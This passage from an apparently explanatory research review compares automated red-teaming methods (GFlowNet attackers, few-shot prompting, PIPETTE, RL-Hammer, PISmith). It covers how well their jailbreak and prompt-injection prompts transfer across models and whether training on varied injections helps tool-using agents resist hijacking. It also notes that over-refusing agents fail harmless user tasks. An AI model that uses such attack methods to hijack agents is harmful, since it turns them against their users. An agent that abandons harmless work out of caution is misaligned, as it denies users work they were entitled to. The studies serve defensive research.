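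### Trying the same prompts on other models

Prompts are also more useful if they work on models the attacker never trained against. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it and tried them on ten other models. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs, and the third column gives the average over the ten models.

| Source of the prompts | Gemma-2b-it | Other models, average | Other models, range |
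|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.3% | 16.7% | 7.7% to 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on known attacks | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% to 6.3% |
| Success-only training | 98.5% | 9.1% | 0% to 90.8% |
| CRT-style novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 13.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 85.2% | 49.7% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The success-only attacker's prompts failed completely on nine of the ten models and worked 91% of the time on the tenth, Mistral-7b-instruct. We would expect this from an attacker that writes nearly the same prompt every time, since its prompts should nearly all work or nearly all fail on a given model. The CRT-style attacker's zero success rates are uninformative because its prompts hadn't worked on Gemma either.

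Variety doesn't fully explain the two-stage GFlowNet's high average. Suppose an attacker has k unrelated attacks, and each has a probability q of working on a new model. The expected share that works is q, however large k is. What rises with k is the chance that at least one works:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 0.1, a single attack has a 10% chance of working on the new model, while a set of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one that works. Variety therefore makes it less likely that every attack fails, but a higher average success rate means that the individual attacks are less specific to Gemma. Training purely for success may make attacks more specific to Gemma, because it encourages the attacker to exploit its target's peculiarities. Few-shot prompting involves no training against Gemma, and its prompts worked nearly as often on the other models as on Gemma.

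In another test, Lee and colleagues trained a two-stage GFlowNet attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and then tried its prompts on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. About 65% of its prompts succeeded, roughly the same share as against Llama-2 itself. They don't report how the other methods did against GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about the value of variety.

These figures also depend on the classifier. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard for models with safety training because an attacker trained with a hate-speech classifier had learned to exploit that classifier's errors. The hate-speech classifier gave some of Llama-2's outright refusals scores of 0.90 or more, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. If they had kept the hate-speech classifier, some prompts that seemed to transfer might only have drawn refusals.

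A stored collection can also help a tester adapt an attacker to a new model. Lee and colleagues took the prompts they had collected while attacking Gemma, rescored them against five other models, kept the ones that worked on each, and repeated only the second stage of training, which takes little compute. The resulting attackers succeeded considerably more often than the unchanged Gemma attacker. Variety should matter a great deal here, because if the prompts were all copies of one another, there would be nothing to choose from. But they didn't test this by repeating the procedure with a less varied collection.

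### Goals the attacker hadn't trained on

Padmakumar and colleagues tested their general-purpose attacker on goals absent from its training, such as making a model produce a link that leaks a user's data. They also changed how they measured success. During training, a language model judged the answers against a list of yes-or-no questions. On the unfamiliar goals, detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, checked the answers for specific patterns. This makes it a good test of usefulness, because an attacker that had only learned to fool the judge would gain little on it.

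Training raised the success rate even without a diversity term. The checkpoint that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on familiar goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar goals the gain was much smaller, from 21% to 29%, though a checkpoint trained against a different target reached 38%.

In the one run where training didn't break down, the diversity term raised success on unfamiliar goals but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. The size of the gain appears only in a chart.

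More varied tactics may not have caused the improvement. Without the diversity term, three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that longer training made the attacker overfit to the familiar goals. A diversity term could reduce overfitting by competing with the success reward. This would slightly lower success on familiar goals and raise it on unfamiliar ones. Stopping training earlier might have had the same effect. The team had expected the diversity term to produce more creative attacks, but they couldn't identify any new features when they read the attacks written with it.

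The garak detectors make errors. The malware detector checks only whether an answer contains code, so it can count harmless code as a success. It also missed code in some languages, including PowerShell. For some goals, every attacker scored zero because the instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for. These errors affect both versions of the attacker, but they could still distort the comparison if, for example, the diversity term changed how often the attacker asked for code.

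### Training agents on more varied injections

He et al. tested whether more varied attacks are better for training tool-using agents to resist prompt injection. They collected injections with PIPETTE, which rewards new strategies, and with RL-Hammer and PISmith, which mostly reworded a few strategies. They then trained agents on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learned to copy what it had done on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

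All the training tasks came from the AgentDyn benchmark, and the tests used 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agents faced three attacks that hadn't appeared in training: ChatInject, which uses prewritten injections, and two search methods that could revise an injection about 250 times per task. The last two columns show the success rate of the most successful attack, so lower numbers mean a better defence.

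| Agent | Injections from | Number collected | Training tasks hijacked | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
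| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith hijacked more training tasks than RL-Hammer and collected more injections, yet agents trained with it were easier to attack in three of the four comparisons. He et al. conclude that an attacker's success rate in training doesn't guarantee a better defence. However, each test task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences between PISmith and RL-Hammer are only one or two tasks. The only large difference is eight tasks, for Qwen with reinforcement learning. Agents trained with PIPETTE did best in all four comparisons, beating the next best by three to six tasks.

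PIPETTE also collected the most injections. He and colleagues didn't equalise the collections, but they acknowledge that these differed in size and sampling, and they don't claim that a lack of varied strategies was the only reason the other agents did worse. For Qwen, though, size is an unlikely explanation. PIPETTE's collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's, and its injections hijacked nearly the same share of tasks. Yet when Qwen was trained on PIPETTE's collection rather than PISmith's, the most successful attack worked less than half as often after reinforcement learning and a fifth as often after supervised fine-tuning. PISmith's collection was 67% larger than RL-Hammer's but didn't give a consistently better defence.

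The evidence that variety helps is weaker for Llama. PIPETTE hijacked about 230 of the 560 training tasks and PISmith about 153, so the agent may have benefited from practising on more tasks rather than from more varied prompts. Running PIPETTE's attacker without its strategy reward and training agents on equally large collections would separate the two explanations.

He and colleagues also measured the downside for ordinary users much more directly than the other defence studies did. Refusing is an adequate response to a harmful request, but an agent that stops work whenever it finds an injection fails a user who asked for something harmless. The agents therefore also attempted 97 AgentDojo tasks with no injections, and the table shows the share they completed.

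| Training data | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B, supervised | Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | 61.9% | 61.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| PISmith | 60.8% | 53.6% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | 59.8% | 58.8% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

Agents trained on PIPETTE's injections completed more harmless tasks than those trained on RL-Hammer's in every case, and more than those trained on PISmith's in three of four cases. In the fourth, they completed one fewer. Their better defence therefore didn't come from giving up on more harmless tasks than the other agents did. The training still reduced the number of tasks completed, particularly for Llama, which completed ten fewer after supervised fine-tuning than with no defence training.

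The full PIPETTE system removes most of this drawback by training the agent to check whether a tool's output contains instructions before it acts, and by rewarding individual words as well as the final outcome. With this training, both agents completed slightly more harmless tasks than they did without defence training. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and more capable model, the success rate of the stronger of the two search methods fell from 70% to 5% of tasks, but the share of users' tasks the agent finished while under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%.

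These last results combine varied injections with a better training method, so they can't show how much the variety contributed. They also don't test CRT's own novelty reward. The evidence that CRT itself leads to a better defence still comes from one small GPT-2 target.
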